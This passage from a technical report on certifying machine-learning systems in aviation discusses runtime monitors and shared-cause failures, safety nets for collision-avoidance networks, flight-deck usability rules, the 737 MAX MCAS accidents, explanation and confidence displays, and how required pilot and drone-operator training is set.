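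ASTM wrote the standard mainly for uncrewed aircraft, although it considers parts of it applicable to crewed ones, and warns that the design may not suit every use. AVSI, an aerospace research consortium, has asked whether such monitors can work for very complex machine-learning applications, and under what conditions they cannot. One requirement is that the monitor can detect danger without relying on the network. Height and speed are easy to measure independently. A runway detector is harder to monitor, because the monitor can detect an error in the runway's position only if it has another source for that position.

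### When the model and the monitor fail together

Suppose a runway detector fails dangerously on one approach in 1,000, and its monitor misses 1% of failures. If the two are independent, the probability of an undetected failure is

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per approach.

Now suppose that a tenth of the detector's failures have a cause that also defeats the monitor, such as low sun shining into a camera that both of them use. The monitor still misses 1% of the others. The probability becomes

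(0.1 × 10⁻³) + (0.9 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻²) = 1.09 × 10⁻⁴,

or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is 11 times higher. On two-hour flights, the independent case meets the target for a major failure condition, but the case with a shared cause, at about 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, does not.

Making the monitor better at catching the other failures hardly helps. Even if it missed only 0.1% of them, the total would still be about 10⁻⁴, because the shared cause accounts for nearly all of it. The applicant would do better to remove the shared cause, for example by giving the monitor a different type of sensor.

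Applicants can easily overlook such a cause if they test the monitor with artificial errors. A team might plant 10,000 wrong runway positions in its test data, find that the monitor misses 1% of them, and use that figure in the safety analysis. The same monitor would miss about 11% of the detector's own failures. To support a figure of 1% by the zero-failure rule, the monitor would have to catch about 300 genuine failures in a row. At one failure per 1,000 approaches, collecting them would take about 300,000 approaches, unless the team can find representative failures more efficiently in a simulator.

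Extra copies of the sensor have the same weakness. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) study a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. For research purposes, they assume assurance level A, a higher level than EASA now accepts for machine-learned components. The system has cameras on the nose and both wings, which protects against dirt on one lens, but fog or worn runway markings could affect all three cameras at once.

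### False alarms

Making a monitor more sensitive usually means that it misses fewer failures but gives more false alarms. Suppose the monitor in the example also gives a false alarm on 1% of good approaches. In 1,000 approaches, it will give about ten false alarms and one genuine one. A pilot who makes 300 landings a year will get about three false alarms a year and a genuine one roughly every three years. That pilot has good reason to expect the next alarm to be false, however clearly the display presents it.

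Even a false-alarm rate of 1% per approach is hard to achieve. If the monitor checks all 600 images from the final minute of the approach and its errors are independent, it can give a false alarm on no more than about one image in 60,000. The designers could require ten bad images in a row before the alarm sounds, but that takes about a second, during which an airliner on approach flies about 70 metres.

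False alarms can also be dangerous. If one makes the crew abandon a landing, the aircraft burns extra fuel and the crew has to fly a demanding manoeuvre close to the ground. In an automatic system, the recovery function might take over from a network that was flying the aircraft correctly. The applicant therefore has to include unnecessary switching in the hazard assessment.

### Safety nets

For some problems, engineers can find every error a neural network makes before it is used in flight. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues did this with simplified, open-source collision-avoidance systems based on early versions of ACAS X. Their design, called a safety net, combines the network with a table of its known errors.

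They began with a complete table of correct advice for a grid of possible encounters and trained networks to reproduce it. They then ran the networks on every point of the grid and stored the correct advice for each point that a network got wrong in an error table. In use, the system gives the stored advice if the encounter is in the error table and otherwise uses the network.

| | Turn advisories | Climb and descent advisories |
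|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Share of points the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the error tables | 1.5 MiB | 221 MiB |

Both systems would fit in a current flight computer, whereas the original table needs at least 4 GiB of memory. On a desktop processor, they produced an output in less than a tenth of a millisecond, and ACAS X needs one about once a second.

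The researchers used the same data for training and testing. This would normally be a serious fault, but it is acceptable here because the network only has to compress a known table, not generalise. The combined system gives the right advice at every grid point, so there is no generalisation gap to estimate at those points. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues argue that this satisfies several of EASA's learning-assurance objectives by design.

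But real encounters fall between grid points. The system moves each encounter to the nearest point, while the original tables interpolate between neighbouring ones, so the two may give different advice. An earlier safety net avoided this problem by using verifiers to prove agreement over continuous regions, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. The new systems are also much simpler than the real ones. The turn system assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, and a version covering the full range of conditions for ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion grid points per network.

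The method suits functions with a few numerical inputs and a trusted answer for every combination. It can't work for a runway detector, because even a 32 × 32 greyscale image with 256 shades has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible pixel combinations, and nobody has a table of the right answers. A safety net also copies any bad advice in the original table, so engineers still have to validate that table.

### Whether a good backup makes the model unnecessary

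One objection to backups is that if a backup is good enough to make an unreliable network safe, it could be used alone. The objection is especially clear for safety nets. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues point out that even the poorest network can be made safe with a larger error table. A network that was wrong everywhere would need the entire original table and would contribute nothing. The network is worth having only because it saves memory, and if the flight computer had enough memory, the table alone would be simpler to certify.

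The objection is weaker when the backup does less than the network. If the network fails, a drone's recovery function may only be able to climb and circle, which keeps the drone safe but doesn't deliver its cargo. The network is still needed for the delivery. ASTM distinguishes recovery functions that only keep the aircraft safe from those that also let it continue its task. The more of the task a backup can do, the more the applicant should have to explain what the network adds.

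A radio landing system would be an excellent backup for a runway detector, but the detector is most useful at small airfields that lack one. There, the backup is likely to be the pilot, and ASTM's standard allows a person to act as the recovery function. A licensed pilot can abandon a landing without any knowledge of machine learning, but must recognise the problem while the aircraft is still high enough to do so.

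## How interface design and usability are judged

When a pilot acts as the backup for a neural network, the display largely determines whether the pilot notices an error in time. Authorities dealt with this problem long before machine learning. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) traces the subject to the Second World War, when Alphonse Chapanis showed that cockpit design caused many errors blamed on pilots. Usability, meaning how easily and reliably the intended users can do their tasks with the equipment, is now a condition of approval for a large aeroplane's flight deck.

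### The flight-deck rule

EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* also contains the European usability rule, CS 25.1302, and detailed guidance on it. The American version, eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, dates from 2013 and is nearly identical. One of its aims was to remove differences between the two sets of standards, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*. Both rules cover equipment that the crew uses from their seats to operate the aeroplane. The applicant must show that qualified crew members trained on the equipment can do their tasks safely with it, on its own and alongside everything else on the flight deck.

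The applicant must first state exactly what the equipment is for. EASA does not accept "enhance situation awareness" without further explanation, because many different displays do that. An assessor can test a more specific purpose, such as "shows how far the aircraft is from the correct glide path to a chosen runway, in daylight and good visibility".

Paragraph (a) of the rule requires the controls and information that the crew needs for its tasks. If the pilot has to choose a runway, the display must let the pilot select one and show the selection.

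Paragraph (b) covers how the equipment presents controls and information. Information must be clear, unambiguous, and no more or less precise than the task needs. If the runway display gave the aircraft's deviation to the nearest centimetre, it would be hard to read and would suggest an accuracy that the network does not have. Controls that the crew needs urgently or often must be easy to reach, and the crew must be able to see the effects of their actions where safety depends on it.

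Under paragraph (c), the equipment's behaviour must be predictable and unambiguous, and the crew must be able to intervene. EASA distinguishes the behaviour that matters to the crew from the internal logic, much of which they do not need to know. A pilot therefore doesn't need to understand a network's weights, but does need to know what the system will do in foreseeable circumstances. That is difficult to know if the network stops detecting the runway in some combination of low sun and wet tarmac that nobody has identified. The applicant's best solution is probably to define an operational design domain that a pilot can recognise from the cockpit, and to add a monitor that removes the guidance outside it.

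Paragraph (d) accepts that good crews make mistakes with good equipment. The design must help them manage errors that are reasonably likely in service, as far as this is practicable. EASA gives four ways to do this:

- the crew can detect the error or recover from it;
- the effect is obvious, and the aircraft can still fly and land safely;
- a guard, a confirmation step or something similar discourages the error;
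- the system's logic or a fault-tolerant design prevents any effect.

More protection isn't always better, because a crew that had to open several guards before shutting down a burning engine might not do it in time. The rule excludes errors of manual flying skill and reckless or malicious acts. Following a believable but wrong glide path would seem to fall within paragraph (d), since the information on the display causes the error.

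Good training does not excuse a poor design. EASA says that authorities used to accept features known to cause errors because they expected training or procedures to deal with them, and that this was often inappropriate. However, the rule assumes a trained crew, so a successful evaluation gives little evidence of how a licensed pilot with no training on the system would perform.

### From mock-up to flight trial

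The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) describes how an applicant plans the compliance work. The applicant lists the crew's tasks for each feature, then rates the feature for novelty, complexity and integration with other systems. A novel but simple feature needs less scrutiny than one that is both novel and complex. The applicant then draws up a matrix that gives a means of compliance for each combination of requirement and feature. An evaluation receives "certification credit" if the authority agrees in advance to count it as evidence.

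Evidence about an interface's design and usability can be a comparison with approved equipment, a description of the design, an analysis, an evaluation or a formal test. An evaluation can use a mock-up or an unfinished version, while a formal test uses equipment that matches the final design. For a new way of managing displays, EASA expects simulations of typical operations as well as analysis.

Suppose an applicant evaluates the runway display for light aircraft. The participants should be private pilots, the intended users. A mock-up is enough to check whether they can reach the controls and read the symbols. In a simulator, 12 pilots fly ten approaches each, and on two the display shows a glide path that is too low. The assessors record whether each pilot notices the error, how long they take to notice it, and whether they abandon the landing correctly. They can also measure workload with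 a questionnaire such as NASA-TLX, in which people rate mental demand, time pressure, effort and similar factors. Flight trials add sunlight, vibration and real radio calls.

The safety assessment should set the pass mark. For example, if an error begins at a height of 150 metres, the aircraft descends at 2.5 metres per second, and the pilot must notice the error by 60 metres, the pilot has (150 − 60) / 2.5 = 36 seconds to notice it. A pilot who takes 50 seconds fails the task, even if they liked using the display.

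If three of the 12 pilots miss the error, the applicant might add a warning that appears when the display disagrees with the aircraft's satellite position. It should then repeat the trial with different pilots, because the first group knows what to look for. The applicant can also keep a feature that causes more errors or delay if it shows that the effect on safety and workload is acceptable. The authority's specialists and test pilots review the evidence, and may try the equipment themselves, before the authority decides whether the equipment complies.

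Even a perfect result from such a trial is weak statistical evidence. If all 12 pilots notice the error, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of similar pilots who would miss it is about 22% (1 − 0.05^(1/12)).

### What Boeing assumed about pilots of the 737 MAX

An evaluation can also mislead if it leaves out part of what the crew would face. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, which used conventional software rather than machine learning. Its MCAS function moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor measured a steep angle between the wing and the airflow. Boeing classified unwanted activation in normal flight as a major failure condition. It assumed that pilots would notice the movement, counter it with their normal controls and, if it continued, cut power to the tail's electric motor with two switches.

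In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee. The usual assumption was that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing also tested pilots' responses by making the tail move in the simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) pointed out in 2019 that Boeing had not simulated the failed sensor that could cause the movement.

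On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS and also set off a vibrating stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. MCAS pushed the nose down again after each correction by the pilots. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The pilots' manual had not described MCAS. A day earlier, a different crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had faced the same fault in the same aircraft and used the switches to stop MCAS.

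In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew also used the switches, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crash killed 157 people.

Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but were wrong. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert a failure could trigger and how those alerts together would affect pilots, and it asked for better methods of checking assumptions about how pilots would respond.

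Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors, act only once per event, and never push harder than a pilot can counter with the control column. Pilots also had to train in a simulator before the FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020. A US law passed the following month requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew.

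Boeing applied for approval of the MAX in 2012, before the FAA adopted § 25.1302, so the usability rule does not appear to have been part of the American certification basis. The rule might not have helped much anyway, because EASA's guidance on system behaviour excludes automatic functions that need little or no action from the crew, and MCAS worked in the background like these. The helicopter weight estimator described earlier would also work in the background if it fed a terrain warning system. An applicant should therefore test how the crew responds when a background model fails, even if the model has no display of its own.

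A trial has to reproduce a failure as the crew would experience it. They may have to interpret several alarms at once, as the Lion Air crew did, or they may get no alarm at all, for example when a network misplaces a runway.

### Explanations at each AI level

EASA considers the existing interface rules sufficient for systems at level 1A, which only present information. Its new objectives begin at level 1B, where the system supports a decision. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* gives a reason for this, arguing that no amount of theoretical training would let a pilot follow a complex model's calculations. The pilot therefore needs an operational explanation, meaning information about why the system produced an output or took an action.

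Ryan describes one such tool, FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in a competition at EASA's September conference. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, intends it to help crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty, while the pilot makes the decision. The table applies EASA's five qualities of a good explanation to a similar tool that recommends an airport when a flight must divert. The tests in the last column are possible ways to check for these qualities and do not come from EASA.

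| Quality | What EASA expects | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The pilot perceives the explanation correctly and understands it in the context of the task | Pilots state the main reason after a brief look |
| Relevant | The pilot can use it to judge whether the output is appropriate | Some recommendations rely on an old weather report, and assessors count how many pilots reject them |
| Suitably detailed | The detail suits the task, the situation and the user's expertise | Assessors compare decision times and errors with short and long versions |
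| Timely | It arrives when the pilot needs it and can use it | Pilots use the tool during a simulated engine failure |
| Valid | The explanation is valid for each output that matters to the task | Engineers change the factor it names and check whether the recommendation changes |

An explanation might give the system's goal, the data it used, the weight of each factor, or the trade-off it made between cost and risk. A pilot can't absorb all of this in an emergency, so EASA wants applicants to balance detail against the effort of reading it, and to let users ask for more. If the system is about to do something that affects the flight, such as lowering the landing gear, the pilot should get the information before it acts, though in a very urgent situation the explanation may come afterwards.

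EASA also suggests that a pilot who trusts the system may accept a less detailed explanation. Less detail reduces workload but could harm safety, because pilots who trust the system are the least likely to check it. A brief explanation should still include the fact most likely to reveal an error, such as the age of the weather report.

Validity is the hardest of the five qualities to show, and EASA proposes no means of compliance for it. Engineers often explain an image network with a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that seem to have influenced the output. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and found that some popular methods still produced very similar maps. A map that barely changes after the network has lost everything it learned cannot explain how the network works. It may still look convincing, because it highlights the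 runway edges that a pilot would expect the network to use.

### Showing how confident the system is

EASA also wants the system to give its level of confidence in an output, based on measurements or on an estimate of uncertainty. The system should check that this confidence stays within set limits, and crews need procedures for when it does not. A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that of 1,000 recommendations given 99% confidence, about 990 should be right. In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks were often overconfident, but that a simple correction after training reduced the problem considerably.

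Confidence figures that are well calibrated on average can still mislead a pilot. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations with 99% confidence, and ten are wrong. If all ten involve airports with thunderstorms nearby, and there are only 20 such cases, the tool is wrong half the time near storms, even though the 99% figure is correct for the whole set. The applicant should therefore check calibration separately for conditions that matter to the pilot, with enough data for each check.

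The display also has to suit the decision. A pilot with 20 seconds to act may not know what to do differently when the display shows 87% rather than 93%. A display with two states, one for normal use and one that tells the pilot to rely on other instruments, would be easier to use. It would give less information, but assessors could test directly whether pilots follow it.

### Sharing tasks and talking to the system

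At level 2A, the system carries out tasks under the pilot's direction. The crew needs feedback on what it is doing. Where procedures require a second person's check, the crew also needs to be able to confirm or reject the system's decisions. At level 2B, the system also has to keep its own record of the situation, propose alternatives, justify them, and change who does what. EASA also wants it to detect poor decisions by the pilot in urgent situations, and suggests stress in the pilot's voice as one possible sign.

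With these functions the system checks the pilot, which reverses the usual relationship. A trial would have to include cases in which the pilot is right and the system objects, since a wrong objection during an emergency could lead the pilot to abandon a good decision for a bad one. There is time to develop such trials. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 systems before 2035.

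Speech makes a system easy to use, but it adds new kinds of error. EASA distinguishes misunderstanding, in which the listener misses part of the literal meaning, from misinterpretation, in which the listener fills a gap incorrectly. The system should detect both from the pilot's replies and actions, then repeat the message, ask a question or show the information on a screen. It must not interrupt a radio call, except perhaps for something more urgent. The pilot must also be able to switch to another way of communicating.

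A fixed vocabulary, like the one controllers use on the radio, reduces ambiguity but gives the pilot more to remember. Free conversation is more ambiguous, and EASA warns that people also tend to overestimate a system that talks like a person. The agency therefore wants the system to provide information about its limits.

EASA wants each gesture to match its command, with a finger pointing up for a climb and down for a descent. The system must ignore gestures that people make while talking. It should also confirm what it has recognised, and pilots shouldn't need a gesture when their hands are busy.

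### The gap in air traffic control

European air traffic control has no equivalent of CS 25.1302. EASA notes that Regulation (EU) 2017/373, the main law on these services, covers controllers' fatigue, stress and rosters but contains no human-factors requirements for the design of their equipment. A provider that changes its system must assess the safety of the change, including its effect on people, but does not have to show that a display is clear or behaves predictably. EASA refers applicants to assessment methods from the European research programme SESAR and from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation.

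The gap in interface requirements is widest for the simplest tools. EASA relies on existing interface rules at level 1A, but no such rules exist for air traffic controllers' tools. A machine-learning tool that predicts how fast an aircraft will climb could therefore be subject to neither existing rules nor the new objectives, even though a controller might use it to keep two aircraft apart.

Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues argue in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation* that fault trees and similar methods used in ordinary safety assessment do not suit human performance, because they handle dependencies and changing situations badly. A fault tree can combine a wrong climb prediction with a controller's failure to notice it, but it can't easily represent a controller who checks carefully in the first week and hardly at all after six months of correct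 predictions.

In September EASA suggested that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. That is a good question to ask about a controller's tool, but without a design rule the authority has less basis for rejecting a weak answer.

### Military interface standards

The US military has more detailed design criteria in MIL-STD-1472, its human engineering standard, which covers controls, displays, labels, alarms and workspaces, among other things. The current version, MIL-STD-1472H, dates from 2020. Many of the criteria are measurable, such as the size of a button or the range of body sizes that a seat must fit. A programme office normally makes the standard binding by including it in the contract, and can adapt it to the equipment.

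Inspectors can measure the size of a button consistently, but no comparable measurement shows whether an operator will recognise that a neural network has labelled an ambulance as a military truck. A targeting display could meet every size requirement in the standard and still make its operator more likely to accept wrong targets.

Human-systems integration is meant to cover more than the interface. A 2022 Pentagon instruction requires programmes to consider human factors engineering together with staffing, personnel, training, safety and health, protection and survivability, and living conditions. This exposes trade-offs that a review of the display alone would miss. For example, a complicated interface might be acceptable for a few specialists with a month of training, but not for thousands of soldiers who get only an afternoon. Britain has a similar process called human factors integration.

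Operational testers often use the System Usability Scale, in which users rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with ten statements about the equipment. The testers convert the answers to a score between 0 and 100. The scale is quick and allows comparisons between systems, but it measures users' opinions. A crew that has never seen a targeting aid make a mistake may give it an excellent score, so testers also need to record what the crew does when the aid is wrong.

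### Experiments with pilots and other users

Several experiments have tested how displays affect people's response to wrong advice. In 2001 Sarter and Schroeder had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can require nearly opposite responses. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display that showed where the ice was, and nine had one that told them what to do. Both displays helped when they were correct, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than those without an aid, especially if the display gave instructions. This supports EASA's decision to ask for more evidence at level 1B than at level 1A, although both displays did harm when they were wrong.

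McGuirl and Sarter tested a confidence display for an icing aid based on a neural network. Thirty instructor pilots flew 28 approaches each. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw a confidence display that updated during flight. Pilots with the updating display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. The experiment is strong evidence that confidence displays can help, but instructors are more experienced than most pilots.

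Explanations have had more mixed results. In a 2016 NASA experiment, Sadler and colleagues asked 12 airline-qualified pilots to act as dispatchers and choose diversion airports for several aircraft. A planning program recommended an airport and gave basic information alone, added a risk rating, or added both the rating and the reasons for it. With more explanation, the pilots trusted the program more, agreed with it more often and checked its recommendations less. The program was designed to recommend the best option, so the experiment could not show whether the pilots would have caught a bad recommendation. A usability trial that measured only satisfaction and speed would probably have favoured the fullest explanation, even though it led pilots to do less of the checking they were there to do.

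In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, laypeople judged the tone of product reviews and answered law-school admission questions with recommendations from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made the participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. These tasks differ greatly from flying, but the result is a reason not to assume that explanations help people find errors.

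Mercado and colleagues found the opposite in 2016, when people directed a group of uncrewed vehicles with the help of a planning program. The program's advice was wrong in three missions out of eight. Participants made better decisions when they saw more of its reasoning and the outcomes it expected, and their workload did not increase. The program was wrong because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants had that information and could check the program's reasoning against it, which is one likely reason the results differed.

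An explanation therefore seems to help when it gives the user a fact to check, and may do harm when it only makes the answer more persuasive. A pilot who is told "Divert to this airport because the weather is good, according to a report from 40 minutes ago" can ask for a newer report, but one who is told "Divert to this airport because it has the highest safety score" has no specific fact to check.

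Designers can also help pilots before they need a recommendation, so that they can form an opinion to compare with the model's answer. In a 2024 study of 32 professional pilots planning diversions, Zhang and colleagues compared support that recommended an airport with support that continuously helped pilots follow the situation and their options. Continuous support helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and they decided faster when they had both kinds of support.

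### Whether another assessor would reach the same result

A certification finding should not depend on which assessor makes it. EASA acknowledges that compliance with rules about human abilities involves a great deal of interpretation. An earlier FAA policy on flight-deck human factors let each certification office set aside the policy's guidelines where it thought them inappropriate. The later rules and guidance are more structured, but assessors still have to decide what counts as clear or predictable.

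Usability specialists often disagree about the same product. In a 2004 study by Molich and colleagues, nine professional teams evaluated the same web-based email service. They reported 310 problems in total, about three-quarters of which appeared in only one team's report. The teams chose their own tasks and methods, so a flight-deck evaluation with agreed scenarios should produce more consistent findings. But the study suggests that an applicant's list of usability problems is probably incomplete.

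Users aren't always consistent in which advice they accept. Hilburn, Westin and Borst recorded how 16 air traffic controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft, then showed each controller their own solutions disguised as a computer's advice. The controllers rejected about a quarter of them. If a controller rejects a learned tool's advice in a trial, the advice isn't necessarily bad, and the same controller might accept it later.

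Some parts of an evaluation can be made repeatable. Under EASA's guidance, applicants should normally show that icons are at least as good as text labels for speed and error rate. An applicant could likewise compare a learned display with the approved equipment it replaces. If the authority and the applicant agreed on the scenarios, planted errors, type of participant and pass mark before the trial, a second team could repeat it with different pilots.

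Such a trial needs more participants than the 12 in the earlier example. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 10% of pilots would miss a particular error, the applicant must test 29 pilots and have all of them notice it. If one misses it, the applicant must test 46 in total, with no further misses. This is practical for a few important errors but not for every combination of weather, workload and failure.

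The safety analysis assigns no probability to crew errors, so the applicant couldn't multiply this 10% by the network's failure rate. The applicant could still use the result to check the assumption that a typical pilot will recognise the error, a check Boeing failed to make under realistic conditions.

People in a trial expect something to go wrong. If the display is wrong on two approaches out of ten, pilots soon learn to watch it closely, whereas in service a pilot may see only one such error in a career. An applicant can make participants less likely to expect errors by telling them that the trial is about something else and planting a single error near the end. Each pilot then provides only one useful observation, so a trial that needs 29 observations needs 29 pilots, and more for each additional error.

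## How the required operator training is set

The pilots in a usability trial should resemble the people who will use the equipment in service, so someone has to decide what those people will know. Describing them as operators "without specialist training" is not specific enough, because the phrase could refer to three different kinds of user.

- A qualified professional with no machine-learning knowledge may still have thousands of flying hours and a full course on the aircraft. Most airline captains fit this description.
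- A professional with no course on this system has a licence but has never used the equipment. A private pilot who rents an aircraft and finds an unfamiliar runway display in it is one example.
- A layperson has no licence at all, like a passenger who presses the button for an emergency automatic landing after the pilot collapses.

Authorities rarely mind the lack of machine-learning knowledge. A missing course takes hours or days to put right, and a missing licence takes months.

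Regulators assume one of these users when they approve an aircraft, and the same aircraft can be acceptable for one pilot and forbidden to another. US sport pilots need at least 20 hours of flight training to fly light aeroplanes, half the minimum for a private pilot. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Operations for Sport Pilots*, a draft advisory circular, bars them from any aircraft that requires a type rating (a qualification for one particular type), because such aircraft are complex and sport pilots have had little training. Removing seats from a larger aeroplane does not make it eligible, because it would be as complex as before, and the FAA considers that complexity inappropriate for "the skill and training capabilities of the sport pilot".

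### From an assumption to a requirement

The applicant first declares, in the concept of operations, the expertise it assumes operators will have. If the aircraft needs a type rating, the authority then examines the training itself. In the United States, a Flight Standardization Board of FAA specialists compares the new aircraft with one that pilots already fly and grades the differences.

| Difference level | Least training the board accepts |
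|---|---|
| A | Reading, such as a bulletin or a page in the manual |
| B | Aided instruction, such as a computer-based course |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces the system |
| D | Practice of whole manoeuvres on a more capable training device |
| E | Training in a full flight simulator or the aircraft, usually for a new type rating |

In one of the board's tests, pilots who are current on the older aircraft fly the new one with no training on the differences. In another, pilots take the proposed course and then a flight check. The second test is close to what a learned system needs, because it measures what pilots can do after the training that ordinary crews will get. But it covers only the failures someone chose to include. The course the FAA accepted for pilots moving to the 737 MAX was computer-based and left out MCAS.

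Since 2014, European manufacturers have had to submit operational suitability data, which include the minimum syllabus for a pilot's type rating. EASA approves the data alongside the design. The manufacturer therefore proposes the training, and airlines and training schools must base their courses on the approved version.

Neither process sets much training for a runway display in a four-seat aircraft, because most light aircraft need no type rating. European private pilots need differences training with an instructor before they first fly an aircraft with certain features, including electronic flight displays and retractable landing gear. That list was not written with machine-learning systems in mind, and a landing aid on its own small screen might not trigger the training requirement.

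The applicant must then rely mainly on the flight manual. Its limitations bind the pilot, so a manufacturer can turn the edge of the operational design domain into a line such as "use in daylight only". This takes the manufacturer very little effort and gives the pilot more to check. The printed limit protects only a pilot who has read it and remembers it, and the private pilot in the rented aircraft may never open the manual's supplement for the display. A monitor that removes the guidance after dark protects that pilot too.

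### Competence and alerts in EASA's guidance

EASA covers competence in the section of its concept paper on organisations, separately from the objectives for the model and the interface. Under these provisions, an organisation should adapt its training to the specific features of AI and ensure that users' licences and certificates take account of those features. The provisions do not specify training hours, a syllabus or a pass mark. An annex lists flight training and simulators among the areas where AI may affect the regulations.

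EASA is more specific about alerts. It expects users' training and instructions to include procedures for when the monitors detect that the system has left its operational design domain or that its confidence is too low. For the runway display, a procedure might require the pilot to abandon the landing if the guidance disappears below 100 metres and the runway is not in plain view. It should also cover guidance that disappears and returns two seconds later, since a pilot could reasonably read that as either a recovery or a warning.

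Under separate objectives on failure management, the system should diagnose its own failure, present the relevant information, propose a solution and help the user carry it out. This reduces what a pilot has to remember from a course taken a year earlier. It does not help with errors that no monitor detects, because the procedure begins with an alert.

EASA told Halldale that its proposed framework covers developing expertise in both industry and the authorities. Authorities need this expertise because an inspector who has never seen a machine-learning system fail is poorly qualified to judge a course on how such systems fail.

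### Whether the AI literacy duty reaches aviation

Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply or use AI systems to take measures to give their staff a sufficient level of AI literacy. The duty has applied since February 2025, and what it requires depends on the staff's existing knowledge and the context of use. Andrew Mitchell of FTE Jerez reminded flight-school managers of the duty in the Halldale article and suggested a training programme as a starting point. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on governments and the Commission, which would only have to encourage AI literacy.

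As adopted in 2024, Article 4 covers AI of every kind, so it applies to an airline whose planners use a language model. Whether it applies to equipment in the aircraft is less clear. For high-risk systems in products under certain listed laws, the Act leaves nearly everything to the sector's own rules, and Article 4 does not apply directly. The list's entry for aircraft refers to uncrewed aircraft, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers a machine-learning display in an airliner. The Act excludes purely military systems. It also does not cover private pilots who fly for pleasure, because it does not treat personal use as deployment.

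In any case, the duty would not adequately replace a course on the specific system, because a captain could learn how neural networks are trained and still not know that the one on board performs badly over wet runways.

### Simplified controls for sport pilots

Some rules deliberately lower the skill that an operator needs. In July 2025 the FAA adopted MOSAIC, a rule that widened the range of light-sport aircraft and created a designation for those with simplified flight controls. The FAA's *MOSAIC Fact Sheet* links this designation to fewer flight hours for a pilot certificate. Conventional software could meet the rule, but it is one of the few that state what a design must provide in return for a less skilled pilot. CustomsMobile's *Special requirements for light-sport category aircraft with simplified flight controls* (2025), a copy of the regulation, gives three conditions:

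- automation manages the flight path and power, and the pilot can intervene only without primary flight controls;
- the design inherently prevents loss of control "under likely circumstances, regardless of pilot input";
- the pilot can quickly and safely stop or alter the flight, and cannot set off this function by accident.

The second condition is much more demanding than the flight-deck rule for large aeroplanes, under which the design is meant to help a trained crew manage its errors. How much more demanding depends on which circumstances count as likely. Gleim Aviation (2026), a training company, reported that the whole rule took effect on 24 July while the accepted means of compliance for the industry standard and further guidance on simplified controls were still missing. The FAA had put the means of compliance out for comment eight days earlier.

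Under a neighbouring regulation, no light-sport aircraft may "require exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength" (CustomsMobile, *Control and maneuverability*, 2025). The limit on alertness could matter for automation, because an assessor would have grounds to reject a design that was safe only if the pilot watched a screen for two hours to catch one rare error.

The FAA still requires anyone commanding an aircraft with simplified controls to have training and an instructor's endorsement for that make and model, according to its pilot briefing *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC)*. A pilot who takes the practical test in one gets a certificate limited to that model, and has to pass another test in an aircraft with conventional controls to remove the limit. Most hours flown in these aircraft don't count towards a higher certificate, as the pilots' association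 AOPA points out. Sport pilots may now fly helicopters, but only those with simplified controls.

The FAA has therefore relaxed the requirement for general piloting skill but kept the required course on the specific model. Even an experienced licensed pilot may not command a model without training on it. The arrangement looks sound in principle, but nobody has tested it in service. When the FAA gave the briefing, no aircraft had the designation and the FAA had not decided what simplified controls would look like.

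### Supervisors of several drones

The FAA's planned rule for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight, Part 108, would go further and drop the pilot certificate. It is not yet final. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the final text since 10 July. The legal deadline is 7 December. The details below come from the August 2025 proposal and may change.

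The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two jobs at companies with an operating certificate. An operations supervisor is responsible for safety and staff training, and flight coordinators oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither needs a pilot certificate. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, describes this as shifting responsibility from the individual pilot to the company. Everyone involved would need training on the regulations and the aircraft's limits, and there would be requirements for recent experience.

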